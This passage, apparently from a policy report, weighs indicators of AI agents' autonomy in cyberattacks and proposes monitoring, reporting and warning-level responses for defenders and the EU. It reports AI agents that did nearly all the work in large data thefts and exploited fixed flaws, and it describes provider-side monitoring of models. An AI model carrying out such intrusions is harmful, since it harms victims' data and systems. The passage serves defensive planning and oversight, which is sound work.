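Cutting human time from 60 minutes to 10 saves $104 per success, but removing the last 10 minutes saves only $21. Halving the price of computing at that point saves $53. On cost alone, a forecaster can learn a lot from how much human correction agents need while they still need plenty, but much less once they need only a few minutes.

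However, the formula assumes an attacker can always buy more skilled time. A small group may have one expert and be unable to hire another. For that group, the last ten minutes of skilled time still limit the number of attacks, and removing them would be worth far more than $21.

Speed is the most directly useful measure for defenders' decisions. If attackers begin exploiting a flaw within hours of the fix's release, a company that installs updates once a month has to change its schedule. The NCSC warns that AI can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But fast attempts don't always succeed. The exploits that followed October's PHP fixes were mostly useless.

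For criminals who can choose among thousands of similar targets, cost per verified success is probably the best single measure, because they care little whether a person or a second attempt solves a problem. For espionage against one particular organisation, the amount of human correction and the skill it takes are more informative, because the attackers cannot switch to an easier target. Speed is most useful for setting deadlines once a warning exists.

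### Proposals for monitoring and reporting

Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, argue that the EU needs a strategy for monitoring autonomous agents in real time. They also call for investment in AI defences and less dependence on American models. To illustrate the risk of that dependence, they cite a US export-control order, issued before they wrote, that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its strongest models, which in practice disabled those models for all customers. The order could have deprived European defenders of their tools and European testers of the models they test, without any decision by the EU.

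Real-time monitoring would address the indicator's worst weakness, the delay in observing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models during training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A public authority would find this harder because it can't directly observe a provider's servers. Monitoring at providers also misses models that attackers run themselves.

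OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments place security duties on model developers, companies that host models, businesses that build products with them, and users. Including hosting companies would help with open-weight models, since some attackers rent computing power instead of owning it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal, because such duties would also raise costs for competitors that serve open models.

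EU law already requires some reporting. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security, gives organisations in important sectors 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet its duties under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a similar Californian law.

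These duties only partly fit the problem. OpenAI's governance document covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a falling need for correction may lead to thousands of thefts, each far smaller than that. Under NIS2, victims report incidents on their own networks, where they can seldom tell whether a person helped the agent. Neither duty is likely to produce a count of how often humans correct these agents.

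The reports would be more useful if providers that ban an account for an attack also gave the number of targets and the number of human interventions, divided into direction, authorization, correction and upkeep. Victims would need to report only whether the intruder reached its goal. An authority that matched the two sets of reports could calculate corrections per verified success every quarter, without publishing anything that identified a victim or helped an attacker.

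### Matching responses to warning levels

A warning level that triggers a more burdensome response should require stronger evidence. The levels below apply to one kind of target at a time, because an agent that no longer needs human help against a small firm may still need it against a bank.

| Level | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A closed model completes a realistic range unaided in most runs | Testers publish within weeks. The developer limits access and watches for misuse. Organisations with similar networks find out how long their urgent fixes would take. |
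| Prepare | An open-weight model matches that result, or investigators confirm a real attack of that kind without correction | Organisations remove exposed keys and outdated software, and rehearse for several intrusions at once. Authorities start collecting counts of interventions. |
| Act | At least two independent observers report repeated, verified successes with little correction | Organisations install urgent fixes within hours or days and staff their monitoring around the clock. Providers and authorities share signs of attack daily. |

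Small, weakly defended networks had probably reached "act" by December 2026. Anthropic has described agents that did nearly all the work in large data thefts, and Google has described an automated system that exploited recently fixed flaws, though neither published enough detail to count the human corrections. Better-protected networks without a security team are at "watch" because of the Zero Energy result. Networks with active defenders are below "watch" because no public test has shown a model completing an attack on one without help, though that may reflect a shortage of tests more than a real limit.

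A false alarm at the lower levels would waste little, because the NCSC says that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. An organisation that removes its exposed keys six months too early is safer in the meantime. Round-the-clock staffing is expensive, though, and people stop taking repeated emergencies seriously. Each "act" warning should therefore expire, perhaps after three months, unless the authority renews it with new evidence.
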